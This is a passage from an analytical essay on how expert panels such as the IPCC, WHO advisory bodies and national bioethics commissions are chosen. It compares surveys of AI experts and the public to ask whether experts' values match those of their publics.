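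Many experts work in a country where they are not citizens, but most do not. Crippa and Bayer found that 77 percent of the 237 experts they studied were citizens of the country where they worked.

Experts' training is less visible than their citizenship. The geographer Esteve Corbera and colleagues used the CVs of Working Group III authors in the fifth assessment to trace where they had studied, and found in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* that US and British institutions dominated. In a summary, *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera wrote that most authors trained in those two countries, although the IPCC formally lists them under a more diverse set. Standring draws a harsher conclusion, that selectors can meet a requirement for global south representation by choosing someone whose professional network is entirely northern.

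This matters for representation if training changes values, but CVs can't show whether it does. José Marengo Orsini, who has worked on eight IPCC reports, was born in Peru, earned his doctorate in the United States and made his career in Brazil. He may have adopted American academics' views on the environment, kept the ones he grew up with, or taken on those of his Brazilian neighbours. The CVs do show that authors from different countries have often trained in the same few university systems, so their opinions may not be independent.

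### American authors without an American government

In 2025, events in the United States tested how much a national seat depends on a national government. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that in February the State Department sent nobody to an IPCC plenary in China, and NASA blocked one of its participants from going. The State Department also cancelled its usual nomination process, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

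Ten universities and colleges with observer status then formed an alliance and made the nominations themselves. They nominated 284 people in April 2025, according to *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, a page of the American Geophysical Union, which hosts the alliance (a later statement on the same page gives 282). Tandon counted 55 authors at US institutions after the selection, down from 74 in the previous assessment. Inside Climate News counted 46 American researchers. Almost no government scientists remained. NOAA had eight authors in the sixth assessment and one in the seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025.

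In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC. The alliance replied that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would continue in their IPCC roles.

American experts therefore still contribute most of their local knowledge, although the US government has withdrawn its consent. It's harder to say how well American values are now represented. Voters elected the administration that withdrew, but most of them may not have wanted it to. The universities had no mandate from the public and didn't claim one. Academic institutions now nominate the American authors, who probably have more similar backgrounds than before, but nobody seems to have checked whether the group's opinions have changed.

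### Shared nationality and governments' comments

An expert could in principle convey her country's concerns without sharing them. Crippa and Bayer looked for one sign of this, which is whether authors respond more readily to requests from their home countries. Each IPCC report has a short *summary for policymakers*. Governments comment on the draft, and the authors can accept or reject their comments.

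Governments made 4,954 comments on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report. Research assistants compared the summary before and after revision to see whether its authors had acted on each comment. Crippa and Bayer then identified the chapters behind each passage and calculated the share of those chapters' authors employed in the commenting country. They kept the 3,646 comments that made a single point about a single passage.

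IPCC authors acted on about 31 percent of comments overall, but on 37 percent of those from the United States and Germany and 43 percent of those from Australia. Crippa and Bayer conclude that comments are more likely to be accepted when they come from a country where some of the responsible authors work. Across countries, the raw correlation between having such authors and getting comments accepted was a weak 0.27, and Belgium and Saint Lucia had high acceptance rates with few or no such authors. Countries with many climate scientists may also write better comments.

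The paper's other evidence is mixed. Crippa and Bayer surveyed 225 IPCC authors, showing them comments and randomly varying which government had supposedly sent each one. The authors didn't favour comments attributed to their own governments. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors find it easier to favour home governments when working on actual reports, because they decide in teams and can cite the underlying report as a justification. That may be right, but authors with no such bias would also produce this survey result. In the real data, authors employed directly by governments didn't favour those governments either, which is evidence against simple political pressure as the explanation. Crippa and Bayer think career incentives explain the pattern better, since governments control appointments and research money.

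Even if the effect is real, the authors are responding to a ministry. Some comments plainly involve national interests or tastes. Argentina, a large beef exporter, asked for "plant-based diets" to be replaced with "low carbon options". The relevant chapters had no authors who worked in Argentina, and they kept the original phrase. An Argentine author might have argued for the change, and many Argentines might have welcomed it, but the request came from their government, and the record doesn't show whether the public cared.

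### How the WHO appoints its advisers

The WHO gives governments a smaller part in choosing experts. Under its *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, an *expert advisory panel* is a standing list of specialists in a field, such as malaria or food additives, whom the WHO can consult by letter. An *expert committee* is a group that the WHO calls together from such lists to discuss a subject and write a report.

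The head of the WHO, the Director-General, appoints its experts. The WHO consults national authorities about candidates, but members serve as international experts and may not take instructions from any government. The Director-General chooses committee members primarily for their ability, but must also look for fair geographical representation, gender balance, a balance between developed and developing countries, and a mix of disciplines.

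The regulations also call for different trends of thought and for practical experience from various parts of the world. This wording is a little broader than the IPCC's "range of views". A committee on childbirth could use it to include both an obstetrician who favours hospital delivery and a midwife who favours home birth, and their disagreement might be partly about values. But the regulations don't call for the mix of views to match that of any country's public.

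Before a WHO meeting, experts fill in a form declaring interests that might bias their advice. Most of the form covers financial interests, such as shares, consulting fees and research grants, but experts must also declare expert testimony and positions in which they have defended a view on the subject. The WHO asks about these commitments to find possible bias, so an activist who has spent years pressing for what most people in her country want would have to declare that work as a potential conflict. The WHO need not exclude her, but sharing the public's view does not count in her favor on the form.

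### Values and preferences in WHO guidelines

The WHO does have a formal place for the public's values in its clinical and public health guidelines, which advise governments and health workers on particular conditions. A *guideline development group* writes the recommendations. The WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* says the group should include technical experts, people who will use the guideline and people affected by it, with a balance of regions and sexes.

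These groups use GRADE, a widely used method for turning medical evidence into recommendations. Early on, the members list the outcomes a treatment might affect and score the importance of each from 1 to 9. Outcomes scored 7 or more are *critical* and carry the most weight. Researchers then review the evidence on each outcome and rate its certainty. Finally, the group weighs the benefits against the harms, considers costs, fairness, acceptability and feasibility, and decides whether to make a strong or a conditional recommendation.

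In GRADE, "values and preferences" means the relative importance that the people affected attach to the outcomes. It influences how strong a recommendation is. If nearly all informed patients would choose a treatment, the group can recommend it strongly. If many would refuse it because the side effects matter more to them than the benefits, the recommendation should normally be conditional, meaning that doctors should discuss the choice with each patient.

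Suppose a drug prevents two heart attacks in every hundred patients but leaves ten with constant nausea. Only patients who think a heart attack is more than five times as bad as constant nausea should take it. A trial of the drug cannot show how patients weigh the two harms. Under GRADE, the group should look for research on what patients think, but for many conditions and countries little exists. The group members then have to estimate patients' values, and they may fall back on their own.

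Clinicians' own values can be a poor substitute for patients' values. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin, a blood thinner, makes strokes less likely but serious bleeding more likely. In Canada, the researchers interviewed 63 doctors who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it, and gave both groups the same descriptions of a stroke and a bleed.

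Researchers asked patients and doctors how many strokes warfarin would have to prevent among a hundred patients over two years to be worth taking. The patients' average was 1.8 and the doctors' 2.5. The patients would accept 17.4 extra bleeds on average, and the doctors 10.3. Because the descriptions fixed the facts, different forecasts can't easily explain the gap. The doctors cared relatively more about avoiding bleeds, perhaps because a doctor who prescribes the drug feels more responsible for a bleed than for a stroke.

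This is a fairly clean but small example, from a single country, of a gap in values between doctors and patients. The doctors come from the kind of pool that guideline groups recruit from, but the patients were older people at risk, not a sample of the public. The example doesn't show that doctors in other countries, such as Malawi, differ from their patients in the same direction, as they would if the gap were shared across countries.

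GRADE is designed for choices between health outcomes, and it works less well for questions about whether people should use a technology at all. Some people object to editing an embryo's genes even if the procedure is perfectly safe, and a trial can't measure that objection as an outcome. A group could consider it under "acceptability", but the method gives no guidance on how much it should count. For subjects like this, the WHO has tended to appoint special advisory groups, as it did for human genome editing and for its 2021 guidance on artificial intelligence in health care, which set out six ethical principles.

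### The committee on human genome editing

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The WHO responded by setting up an expert advisory committee of 18 members from 15 countries to propose standards for governing human gene editing. The co-chairs were Edwin Cameron, a judge on South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration.

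The other members included geneticists, bioethicists and lawyers from Australia, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Panama, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Britain, as well as a second South African and two more Americans. Few advisory bodies of this size have a wider geographical spread. But nearly all the members had advanced degrees, and most had worked on genetics, medicine or ethics for years.

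After its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee said it would be irresponsible at that time for anyone to go ahead with clinical uses of *germline* editing, which makes changes that a child's descendants can inherit. Its final reports, in July 2021, were mostly about oversight. The committee recommended a registry of research, a way to report illegal or unsafe experiments, measures against medical travel to poorly regulated countries, and more public education and engagement. It didn't say there whether heritable editing would be right if it became safe.

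The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 20 publics about gene editing from October 2019 to March 2020. *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) reports that a median of 70 percent across these publics thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. The median was 60 percent for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life and 14 percent for making the baby more intelligent.

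The committee's 2019 statement seems much more cautious than the public responses in these figures, but the difference isn't evidence of a value gap between the experts and the public. The committee was judging whether anyone should proceed with the techniques of 2019, which could cause unintended mutations. Pew's question about treating disease didn't mention that risk. A person could consistently tell Pew that the treatment was appropriate and agree with the committee that nobody should try it yet.

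Pew's results also depend heavily on the question. When Pew asked about scientific research on gene editing in general, a median of 63 percent called it a misuse of technology and 30 percent called it appropriate. Evidently many people disapprove of gene editing in general but would allow it for a sick baby. A member who wanted to speak for her public would have to decide which answer to convey. A committee writing rules for specific uses would have more reason to consider the answer about a sick baby.

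The 20 publics Pew surveyed include nine of the committee's 15 countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Poland, Britain and the United States. Those nine countries supplied 11 of the 18 members. The other seven members came from Africa, China, Panama and Saudi Arabia, none of which Pew surveyed. Public opinion was least documented in those places, so these members' knowledge of local views may have been especially valuable, but it would also have been hard for anyone to check what they said about those views.

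No published study appears to compare the values of WHO advisers with those of their publics. Research on the values of IPCC authors is only slightly more extensive, with some surveys of their opinions on climate engineering. Membership lists are good evidence of descriptive representation, but they don't show what members value. They show that the WHO's genome editing committee had members from 15 countries, and that women hold 46 percent of the places in the IPCC's current assessment.

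In March 2019, Françoise Baylis, a philosopher and the committee's Canadian member, joined a group of scientists and ethicists in publicly calling for a moratorium on heritable editing. Her support for a moratorium is much better evidence of her values than her nationality is, but no one could learn of it from the committee's list of countries or the WHO's rules on balance. Finding out whether the 18 members agreed with their compatriots would have required asking them Pew's questions.

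## Surveys that ask experts and publics the same questions

Several research teams have asked experts and members of the public identical questions about AI, though nobody seems to have asked the WHO committee Pew's questions about gene editing. The paired AI surveys are the most direct evidence available on value gaps, but their experts come from the pool that AI panels recruit from rather than from the panels. Many of the questions also mix values with forecasts, so readers need to separate the two before using the answers as evidence about either.

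### American experts and American adults

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits from random home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the national population.

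Finding the experts was harder because no list of American AI experts exists. Pew Research Center made one by collecting the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, a major research meeting, as well as a conference on fairness and accountability and trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo. After Pew removed people who seemed to live abroad, the list had 8,377 people, 7,933 of them with email addresses. The first invitations brought in very few answers, so Pew rewrote them and added a $25 gift card. Twelve percent of the people on the list completed the survey.

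Of the experts who replied to Pew, 74 percent were men, 86 percent had a postgraduate education and 79 percent were under 45. Two thirds worked at a college or university, and 40 percent were students. Half were Asian and only 2 percent were Black. Pew couldn't weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the field, and it warns that they represent only the experts who replied. Pew also chose experts by where they lived, not by nationality.

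The table gives the main results and a rough judgement of what each question measures. Overlap is the share of the two groups' answers that match, calculated from Pew's published percentages for each answer option.

| Pew's question | Mainly measures | Experts | Public | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably make humans more productive | Forecast | 74% | 17% | 43% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm you | Forecast | 76% | 24% | 48% |
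| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | Forecast, some value | 56% | 17% | 60% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Forecast | 39% | 64% | 68% |
| AI will probably cause major harm to humans | Forecast | 20% | 35% | 72% |
| You will one day trust AI with important decisions | Both | 51% | 13% | 61% |
| You are more excited than concerned | Both | 47% | 11% | 64% |
| You are very concerned about AI causing job loss | Both | 25% | 56% | 68% |
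| You are very concerned about bias in AI decisions | Both | 55% | 55% | 93% |
| You want more control over AI in your life | Value | 57% | 55% | 78% |
| You worry more about too little regulation than too much | Both | 56% | 58% | 93% |

("Probably" here means that people chose "extremely likely" or "very likely", and "very concerned" includes "extremely concerned".)

The largest gaps are on forecasts. When answers about AI's effect on the country are scored from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), experts average 0.66 and the public 0.41, excluding people who were unsure. This 0.25 gap is a little larger than the shared gap of 0.20 in the invented panel of forty experts. Adding countries to a panel would help very little if its members all leaned this far from their publics. Pew's figures cover only the United States, however, so they can't show how much of this gap exists elsewhere.

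This disagreement is mostly about what will happen, so it is also not obvious that a representative panel should remove the gap. If experts are right that AI will make people more productive, a panel that shared the public's doubts would be less accurate. But experts may be wrong, or may judge the technology they work on too favourably.

The experts were more pessimistic than the public on some questions, so general enthusiasm for AI does not fully explain the gap between the two groups. More experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62 percent, against 33 percent of the public) and lawyers (38 against 23 percent). More also expected it to harm elections (61 against 50 percent).

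### How much Pew's agreement means

The results on control and regulation most strongly suggest that experts can speak for the public, but both look weaker on close inspection.

Pew Research Center asked experts and the public whether they were comfortable with the control they had over how AI is used in their lives or would like more. Almost equal shares of the two groups wanted more, but 26 percent of the public were unsure, compared with 4 percent of the experts. Among people who had an opinion, 74 percent of the public and 60 percent of the experts wanted more control. The experts were also more likely to think they already had at least "quite a bit" of control over whether AI is used in their lives (23 percent, compared with 14 percent of the public).

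Pew's regulation question asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far or not far enough. The answer depends on both what people want and what they expect the government to do. An engineer who wants light rules but expects none would answer "not far enough", and so would a parent who wants strict rules but expects light ones, even though the two would disagree about what a law should say. Pew asked before the 2024 presidential election, so people were also guessing which government would do the regulating.

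Still, only 28 percent of the experts were more afraid of excessive regulation than of too little, which contradicts the common view that experts oppose the rules a worried public wants.

Experts and the public are more likely to have a real difference in values over job loss. Experts are less worried about it, and they are also less likely to expect it, so their forecasts could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If everyone who is very concerned about job loss also expects fewer jobs, then about 64 percent of the experts who expect fewer jobs are very concerned (25 out of 39), compared with 88 percent of the public who expect the same (56 out of 64). This assumption is crude, because some people may worry about losses that other industries will make up for. Still, the comparison suggests that experts and members of the public who expect the same job losses may not be equally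 concerned about them. AI researchers had less reason to fear for their own jobs, at least in 2024.

### Similar forecasts and different limits

A survey about whether AI could have subjective experience produced almost the opposite pattern. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and to a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain.

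The two groups' forecasts were close. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, a 25 percent chance that they would by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 percent. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a timeline to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the groups. The public did give a higher chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience, with a median of 25 percent compared with the researchers' 10 percent.

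The two groups differed more on what anyone should do about it.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Developers should start on safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |
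| It should have rights to things like energy and updates | 35% agree | 49% agree |

Most researchers disagreed with a self-imposed ban by developers on building such systems, while the public leaned in favour of one. A panel on AI ethics might face this sort of question, and a panel of typical researchers would probably take the opposite side from a typical group of American adults.

Even here, some of the gap may reflect different forecasts rather than different values. Fifty-nine percent of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46 percent of the researchers. People who expect more danger have a reason to want a ban, whatever their values. But the 13-point difference on danger seems too small to explain all of the 24-point difference on building, especially since many people in both groups expected more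 danger.

The regulation result from Dreksler and colleagues also helps interpret Pew's. When Dreksler and colleagues named something specific for governments to do immediately, the agreement between experts and the public on regulation disappeared. Pew asked about AI as it is used now, while Dreksler and colleagues asked about machines that may never exist. Still, a panel that knows only that its public wants more regulation can infer little about which rules that public would accept.

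Researchers and the public gave similar answers to some value questions as well as to forecasts. Both groups wanted roughly the same level of confidence that a system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration, 65 percent for the median researcher and 67 percent for the public. Both were divided over whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake. Neither question showed a detectable gap between the groups, though a larger sample might reveal one. Each person answered only half of the fourteen statements on governance, risks and benefits, so those results rest on roughly 290 researchers and 410 adults.

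The two samples also differ in nationality. Dreksler and colleagues defined the researchers by where they had published, while the public sample was American. If a researcher in Zurich and an adult in Ohio answer differently, the reason may be profession or country.

### Prediction and evaluation in Germany

The best attempt to separate the two kinds of judgement comes from RWTH Aachen University. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, showing each person 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from "carries out medical diagnoses" to "is a family member".

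People rated each statement on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative "should it come true". The last rating is the closest to a pure value judgement because it asks people to set aside whether they believe the prediction. Brauner and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

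On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35), more useful (15 against −5) and less negative (−4 against −20). These averages combine quite different kinds of disagreement.

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Good or bad: experts | Good or bad: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | −48 | −44 |
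| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| decides on medical treatments | +47 | +30 | +39 | −15 |
| independently drives automobiles | +60 | +69 | +50 | +4 |
| supervises our behavior in public | +71 | +55 | −51 | −22 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 | +44 | −5 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

In the German survey, the public expects AI to make people lonely and the experts don't, but both dislike the idea about equally. In the American survey, 57 percent of the public and 37 percent of the experts were very concerned about AI reducing the connection between people. The German answers suggest that a gap like this could come entirely from different expectations about AI, without any difference in values.

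The opposite holds for self-driving cars. The public thinks they are slightly more likely than the experts do, but is close to neutral about them, while the experts are keen. The public also rates them as much riskier (+36 against −11), so the two groups may differ in how much they like the cars because they disagree about accident rates.

The experts think job losses are slightly more likely than the public does, but they are close to neutral about them, while the public thinks they would be bad. Experts also worried less than the public in the American results, but the gap here is harder to explain by differences in forecasts.

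The experts were generally more permissive than the public, but they objected more to surveillance. A panel of AI experts that followed its members' own preferences might therefore restrict cameras in public places more than Germans would like.

Across all 71 statements, the experts' and the public's ratings of how good or bad each development would be had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for their ratings of how likely it was. The two groups mostly agree about which developments are better than others, and agree somewhat less about which are likely.

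### Problems with the German ratings

Some of the public's answers are hard to take literally, since hardly anyone can think that human extinction is only as bad as loneliness, or that new jobs are bad. The public's average rating for AI destroying humanity was −43, about the same as for loneliness and less negative than for AI making political decisions (−50). Their average ratings were also slightly negative for AI creating many jobs and for AI increasing the wealth of many people (−10).

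Members of the public may have answered quickly, since their median time for the whole survey, which included many other questions, was under ten minutes. Some probably gave lower ratings to anything that mentioned "AI", or were unwilling to rate an outcome as good if they didn't believe it would happen. The experts also used more of the scale. If the public mostly chose ratings near the middle, it would seem less opposed than the experts to terrible outcomes and less pleased about wonderful ones, even if both groups had the same values. This could explain much of the gap on surveillance, for example, but not the gap on job losses, where the public gave the more extreme answer.

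The expert sample is also weak. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 people through their own networks, journals and conferences, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 people whose answers they kept, 77 were from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. Sixty-two of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, rather than as experts. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement was rated by only about 25 people. The experts answered in English and the public in German. The averages over all 71 statements are reasonably reliable, but a difference of ten or fifteen points on a single statement may be noise.

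### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each matter to people's overall view of AI. For each person they averaged the ratings over the 15 statements. They then fitted an equation that predicts the overall rating *v* from perceived risk *r* and perceived usefulness *u*. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results were:

Experts: *v* = −10.1 − 0.195*r* + 0.623*u*

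Public: *v* = −3.6 − 0.361*r* + 0.703*u*

If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one sees ten points more risk, the equation predicts that this person will rate AI 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference would be about 2 points. A point of usefulness counts 3.19 times as much as a point of risk in the equation for experts, and 1.95 times as much in the equation for the public.

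This looks like purely a gap in values, with AI experts caring less about danger than the public does. If they really do, they would set looser safety thresholds than the public even when both accepted the same probabilities, as the more relaxed panellist does in the solvent example.

The whole gap between experts' and the public's average ratings of AI comes from experts seeing less risk and more usefulness, not from the different weights the two groups give these perceptions. Putting the experts' average perceptions of risk (*r* = 19.3) and usefulness (*u* = 15.3) into the public's equation predicts a rating of about 0, slightly higher than the experts' actual −4. Putting the public's perceptions (*r* = 34.7, *u* = −5.2) into the experts' equation predicts about −20, which matches the public's actual rating.

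Whether this is a forecast gap depends on what people meant by "risk" and "useful". Risk sounds factual, but usefulness depends on what someone wants. A program that chooses a patient's treatment is useful to someone who wants the most accurate choice, but less useful to someone who wants a doctor to take responsibility.

The experts' weight on risk is also imprecise. Given its margin of error, their ratio could be from about 2 to about 7, and the low end is nearly the public's figure. The weights are also inferred from differences between people. Nobody asked the participants how many benefits would make up for a given harm, the question the Canadian researchers put to doctors and patients considering warfarin.

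### Consent to the use of training data

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, images and video, much of it collected from the internet without asking the people who made it. Whether this should be allowed is mostly a question of values, since people can agree on what developers do and still disagree about whether it is fair.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Thirty-one percent of the practitioners were in favour and 64 percent were against, compared with 4 percent and 90 percent of the public.

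Loakman and Lin discuss the answers as views about copyrighted work, but their question didn't mention copyright, and a person could object to a company using her holiday photographs for privacy reasons. It would be safer to read the answers as views about consent. Majorities of both groups took the same position, so a panel of these practitioners would vote as the public would. But almost a third of the panel would hold a view that very few members of the public share.

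The sample makes even this reading doubtful. Loakman and Lin recruited a convenience sample through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer each other's surveys. Most participants were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. The result is based on about 24 practitioners and 8 members of the public who said yes.

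Loakman and Lin's public respondents were also gloomier than Pew's. Seventy-seven percent expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, while 35 percent of the adults in Pew's survey expected a negative effect on the United States. The most likely explanation is that people who dislike AI were keener to fill in a survey about it, but opinion may also have soured between 2024 and 2025, when Loakman and Lin collected their answers, and Europeans may be gloomier than Americans.

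Another survey found a much smaller gap than Loakman and Lin's 27 points on a similar question. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25 percent of AI researchers in industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public on this, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, so even the direction of the gap may depend on which experts a survey reaches. Wording could also explain part of the difference between the surveys, because Loakman and Lin put the lack of consent into the question itself.

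Wording can matter a great deal when surveys ask about rights for AI. Loakman and Lin asked whether an AI system would ever need protections similar to human rights. Experts and the public both leaned towards no, the public more strongly. Dreksler and colleagues told people to assume that an AI system had subjective experience, and then asked which rights it should have. They reported a significant difference on only one type of right, which the public was more willing to grant. The two surveys asked about different rights, so they don't contradict each other. But answers to the first question could be influenced by whether people expect AI ever to have subjective experience. When people were told to assume that it did, the public did not look less sympathetic than the experts.

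### Which experts the survey reached

American data show the same contrast between academics and industry researchers. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of Pew's report, found that 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 60 percent of the experts at universities but only 39 percent of those at private companies. On this question, academics match the public's distrust almost exactly, while an industry researcher would probably not share it.

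Where experts worked mattered less for their optimism. Sixty-three percent of industry experts and 55 percent of academics expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17 percent of the public. Sex made more of a difference, with 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expecting a positive effect. If half of the experts had been women, Pew's overall figure for experts would have been about 50 percent instead of 56.

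The people who choose a panel can therefore somewhat affect its gap with the public, even when they recruit only AI experts. A panel drawn mainly from universities would be closer to the American public on trust in companies and, on this evidence, somewhat closer on training data, but it would still be far more hopeful about what AI will do.

### Whether the gaps recur across countries

In both the United States and Germany, experts were more favourable to AI than the public, saw more benefit in it, and worried less about job losses. In Loakman and Lin's survey, the mostly European practitioners were also more positive than the public. These results are consistent with experts in different countries differing from their publics in similar ways, which is a reason to doubt that adding a German expert to an American panel would bring it much closer to the two publics.

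The two countries' results can't be properly compared because the surveys asked different questions about jobs. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs overall, and the American experts were less likely than the public to say fewer. Brauner and colleagues asked separately about AI destroying jobs and creating them, and the German experts thought both were more likely than the public did. The American experts may be more optimistic about work than their public and the German experts more pessimistic, but it is just as possible that the two groups of experts agree entirely, and expect AI to destroy many jobs and create many others.

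The gap between experts and the public can differ in direction from place to place. The clearest example concerns religion, which affects what people think of embryo research and gene editing. Elaine Howard Ecklund, a sociologist at Rice University, and her colleagues surveyed biologists and physicists in France, Hong Kong, India, Italy, Taiwan, Turkey, Britain and the United States. *Religion among Scientists in International Context* (2016) reports that scientists were less religious than the general population in most of these places, but more religious in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

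An American who assumed that scientists are secular would be wrong about both places. A gap that changes direction like this adds to *t* rather than *B*, so a large panel can average some of it out. It wouldn't cancel completely here, because most of the gaps are in the same direction. Religious identity is also only indirect evidence of technology values, since a religious physicist in Taipei may not object to editing embryos.

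Research on climate engineering covers more countries but surveys experts and publics separately. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports a survey of negotiators and scientists involved in international climate policy. Those who expected severe damage in their home country were more supportive of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, than those who expected less. *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South* (Chad Baum and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the public in 30 countries. Support was higher in the global south, where people tend to be more exposed to climate change.

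These results point in the same direction. If danger at home makes both experts and citizens more willing to consider the technology, an expert from a vulnerable country may share part of her compatriots' outlook that a Norwegian colleague would not. That would be a better argument for national seats than anything in the AI surveys. But the two teams asked different questions in different years, so the gap between a country's expert and public figures has no clear meaning, and the studies can't show whether Indian climate experts are more or less cautious than Indians in general.

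Evidence comparing experts and publics on AI is thinnest in the countries where panels most need it. *Conditional Values*, a 24-country analysis of opinion about AI, included publics in Bangladesh, Bolivia and Kenya but no expert samples. Expert surveys, meanwhile, include few experts from such countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 international experts on AI risk. Of the 211 with a recorded region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

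Two people are too few to show what African AI experts think. If individual views have a spread of 0.45, as in the earlier example, the average of two experts would typically miss the profession's average by 0.32, more than the American gap on AI's effect on the country.

To detect a gap of 0.25 reliably, a survey would need only about 25 experts chosen at random in a country, along with an ordinary opinion poll. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, so it is possible to reach many of them. If 25 AI researchers in Kenya answered Pew's questions, that would be enough to show whether Kenya had a gap as large as the American one.

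## Bioethicists, ethics commissions and public opinion

Governments put AI researchers on panels mainly for their knowledge of AI, but they appoint bioethics commissions to judge what doctors and scientists may do. These commissions are therefore the closest precedent for experts whose job is to judge values. When commission members disagree with the public, better forecasting is less likely to be the reason than it is for AI researchers.

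### How governments appoint ethics commissions

Recent US presidents have appointed their own commissions. George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics had up to 18 members, and Barack Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues had up to 13. Neither reserved seats for particular religions or philosophies, and the president chose every member, so he could choose the commission's overall leaning.

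In July 2002, ten members of Bush's council recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for medical research, while seven would have allowed the research under regulation. In May 2002, 52 percent of Americans called medical research on stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable and 39 percent called it wrong (Gallup 2024, trend tables). The poll question didn't mention cloning. Someone who accepts research on embryos left over from fertility treatment may still object to making embryos for research, so the council and the public didn't necessarily disagree. In 2004 the White House dropped Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist on the council who had criticised its work on embryo research.

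France's national ethics committee (CCNE) dates from 1983 and now has 45 members and a president. The head of state appoints five members from the country's "main philosophical and spiritual families", usually including a Catholic, a Protestant, a Jew and a Muslim. Most of the others come from research institutions or from public bodies that choose people for their competence and interest in ethics. A 2021 law added seats for associations, such as patients' groups.

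The German Ethics Council has 26 members. Parliament proposes half of them and the federal government the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years. The council's founding law calls for a mix of disciplines, including theology, and for a range of ethical approaches and opinions. It doesn't reserve seats for churches, although theologians regularly sit on the council.

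The German rule is broader than the IPCC's "range of views", which covers only views held among scientists. The French seats provide descriptive representation by belief. But none of the three systems requires anyone to compare members' opinions with the public's.

### The views of American bioethicists

*Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports the Views in Bioethics Survey of 824 US bioethicists, which covered issues such as abortion, assisted dying and the allocation of scarce treatments. The survey is evidence about the pool from which American commissions recruit, not about commission members.

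Pierson and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had presented at the 2021 or 2022 conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities or was affiliated with a US training programme in bioethics. According to Pierson's online summary, *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, 48 percent of the 1,713 people they contacted completed the survey. This is a good response rate for a survey of experts, compared with 12 percent for Pew's survey of AI experts.

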